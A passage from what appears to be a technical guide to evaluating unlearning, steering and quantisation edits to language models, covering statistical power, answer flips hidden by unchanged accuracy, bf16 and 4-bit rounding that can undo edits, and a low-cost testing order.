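These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage or person aren't. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. TOFU, with 20 questions per author, has the same problem. Researchers can correct for it by treating authors or passages, rather than questions, as the independent units. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026 work by Messing that found typical evaluations report standard errors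 40–60% too small.

For written answers, sampling the model several times per question also helps, but less than adding questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly, sampling a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions takes about as much computation and cuts it by half.

A test that finds no significant loss doesn't show that the loss is small, since it may just have had too few questions. To show that the loss is below a limit $m$, the whole plausible range has to be within that limit. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions:

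$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the share of answers that change correctness. If 10% change, showing that the loss is under 2 points takes about 1,550 questions, and showing that it is under 1 point takes about 6,200. That gives an 80% chance of success when there is no real loss, and any real loss raises the number. (Singh uses the formula for a stricter claim, that the score has neither fallen nor risen by more than $m$. For that claim, the chance of success is only about 60%.)

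Very tight limits on accuracy loss can reject harmless edits. Raj's multiple-choice tests had 1,172 to 1,500 questions each. If 5% of 1,500 answers switch between right and wrong but accuracy stays the same, the 95% confidence interval still extends to a loss of 1.1 points, which exceeds a 1-point limit. With that limit, Raj's procedure chose no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and Raj acknowledges that sampling error may explain part of the low success rate.

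Taking the worst case over many attacks creates the opposite problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and the developer tests each one on a separate set of 200 questions. The highest score will typically be about 14%. Rerunning the best attack on new questions removes most of this error.

### Equal scores can hide changed answers

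An edited model can have the same accuracy as the original but give different answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of quantising models on seven tests and counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Dutta and colleagues explain why gains and losses balance even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. The gap in probability between a model's top two options is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

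In a hypothetical test, a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Compression changes 5% of the right answers, so the model loses 30. It also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers, which is 60, and if half of those change to the correct option, the model gains 30. Half is more than the one in three expected from random choice, because the correct option is often the model's second choice. Accuracy is still 60%, but 60 answers have switched between right and wrong.

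*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a rule for how often a model's top choice changes when the disturbance is small and random:

$$\text{share changed} \approx \frac{\rho\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbance to each token's score, and $\rho$ measures how common near-ties are. Doubling $\sigma$ doubles the number of changed choices, and more choices change in a model where near-ties are more common.

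Singh later found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models. The median share of flipped answers was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Some answers had flipped in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy.

All this evidence comes from compression, but gains and losses can cancel out in the total score after any edit. Flips matter most when the lost answers have something in common. If an unlearned model loses 30 correct answers about virology and gains 30 on other subjects, its total score is unchanged, but it has become worse at virology. Reporting gains and losses by topic would reveal this. Some flips are noise, particularly when the model samples its words at random, so the fair comparison is with the number of flips between two runs of the unedited model.

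For the same reason, researchers shouldn't measure net damage only on questions that the original model got right. The score on those questions can only fall, so even the original model could seem to have lost capability if it were run a second time.

### Testing the copy that people will run

Rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits for publication can erase small edits. Developers often use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits.

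The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers depends on their size. A weight of 0.0123 has neighbours about 0.000061 away. If an edit moves the weight by less than half that gap, rounding puts it back where it started. As Proud and Fram write the rule, an update $\Delta w$ away from zero vanishes when

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w_0| \rfloor - 8}$$

where $w_0$ is the original weight, already stored in bf16, and the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For 0.0123, the limit is $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003. An update of 0.00001 disappears, while one of 0.0001 survives, though rounding changes it slightly. In general, the limit is 0.2–0.4% of the weight. Gentle unlearning, which developers prefer because it does less damage, is the most likely to fall below it.

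When Proud and Fram unlearned Perl with gradient ascent and SimNPO, the likelihood of correct answers fell 2.3 to 7.2 times as far in the 32-bit models as in their saved bf16 copies. A developer who tested only the 32-bit model would have greatly overestimated the forgetting in the published bf16 copy. The comparison used one run per method and measured likelihood instead of working code. The bf16 copies also ran their calculations in 16 bits, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole difference.

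Counting the updates lost in conversion can't replace testing the model. In another experiment, conversion erased 37–41% of the updates that had removed a model's refusals, but the number of harmful requests the model complied with changed by at most 8 out of 200.

Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, found a more dramatic case in models whose published weights can take only three values. They fine-tuned one on GSM8K with a deliberately low learning rate. Under a strict rule about answer format, its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 0.8% when they exported it through bf16. When they accepted the last number in each reply, it fell only to 47.1%, so the export had mostly undone the training in format. They detected no difference at the much higher learning rate that the model's developer recommends.

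Users may also compress a model further. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, at full precision, models unlearned with safeguards for general ability kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and that quantisation to 4 bits raised this to 83%. Compressing a model requires no knowledge of the forgotten material, so testing a 4-bit copy belongs among the recovery attempts in $A(B)$ that take the least effort.

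Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of this to the training code. Two widely used codebases, when run on a single GPU, store the weights in bf16 throughout training. Most updates are too small to change the stored weights, and 83–95% of the weights never change. The weights that change are mostly close to zero, where bf16 numbers are closer together. Some 4-bit formats round nearly all of those small weights to the same few values, which erases the edit.

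A test of this explanation changed only how the program rounded each update. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with odds that preserve small updates on average. 4-bit compression raised a model's score for reproducing forgotten news articles by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding, but by only 2.1 points with stochastic rounding. The two models' weights had also moved by different amounts overall, which may explain part of the gap.

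Yuan and Yuan recommend checking what share of the weights changed during training, a check that takes little computation. They also note that one of the codebases keeps 32-bit weights when it runs on several GPUs. Two teams could therefore use the same program and settings and get models that respond differently to compression.

### What to run first when money is short

The cheapest tests are good for rejecting bad edits, but a model that passes them still needs the expensive ones. Since a single failure is enough to reject an edit, it makes sense to start with tests that cost little and often fail:

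1. Convert the model to the format that users will run, check how many weights moved, and use perplexity and a gibberish classifier to discard collapsed models.
2. Ask about the target directly, with four options, and as yes-or-no questions about each candidate answer. These need only a few tokens per question.
3. Give the model a few hundred maths or coding problems with written solutions, along with short questions on topics close to the target.
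4. Repeat the target questions on a 4-bit copy and with several samples per question.
5. Run relearning tests, with a control for what the fine-tuning itself teaches.
6. Add random interventions and, if possible, a retain-only model.

The model in the invented example would fail at the second step, so the developer would not have to run the later ones. For steering, the developer can omit the target questions and the attempts to recover the target, and should test a few random vectors earlier, since they need no training.

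If there is money for only one test of retained abilities, written maths or code is probably a better choice than MMLU, because thousands of one-letter questions could miss a 14-point loss on written problems. A test of 200 written problems would be enough to detect that loss. If 20% of answers change correctness after the edit, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 3 points. At 300 tokens per answer, the test would take 60,000 tokens per model. It would be too small to detect a 2-point loss.

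Researchers can also divide their compute unevenly between tests. Yang and colleagues ran quick tests such as MMLU for all 500 of their steering concepts, and slower ones such as competition maths for a fixed set of 50. Fixing the set in advance keeps methods comparable and stops researchers from picking the concepts with the best results. Comparing free-text answers, which revealed side effects of unlearning Harry Potter, can suggest what to test with the remaining compute.

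Publishing every answer along with the scores takes almost no extra effort. Singh's audit recommends this for compressed models, and none of the 16 claims it examined came with the answers from the tests used to support them. With the individual answers, other researchers can count flips, apply a different scoring rule or look for losses in subjects the developer didn't check.
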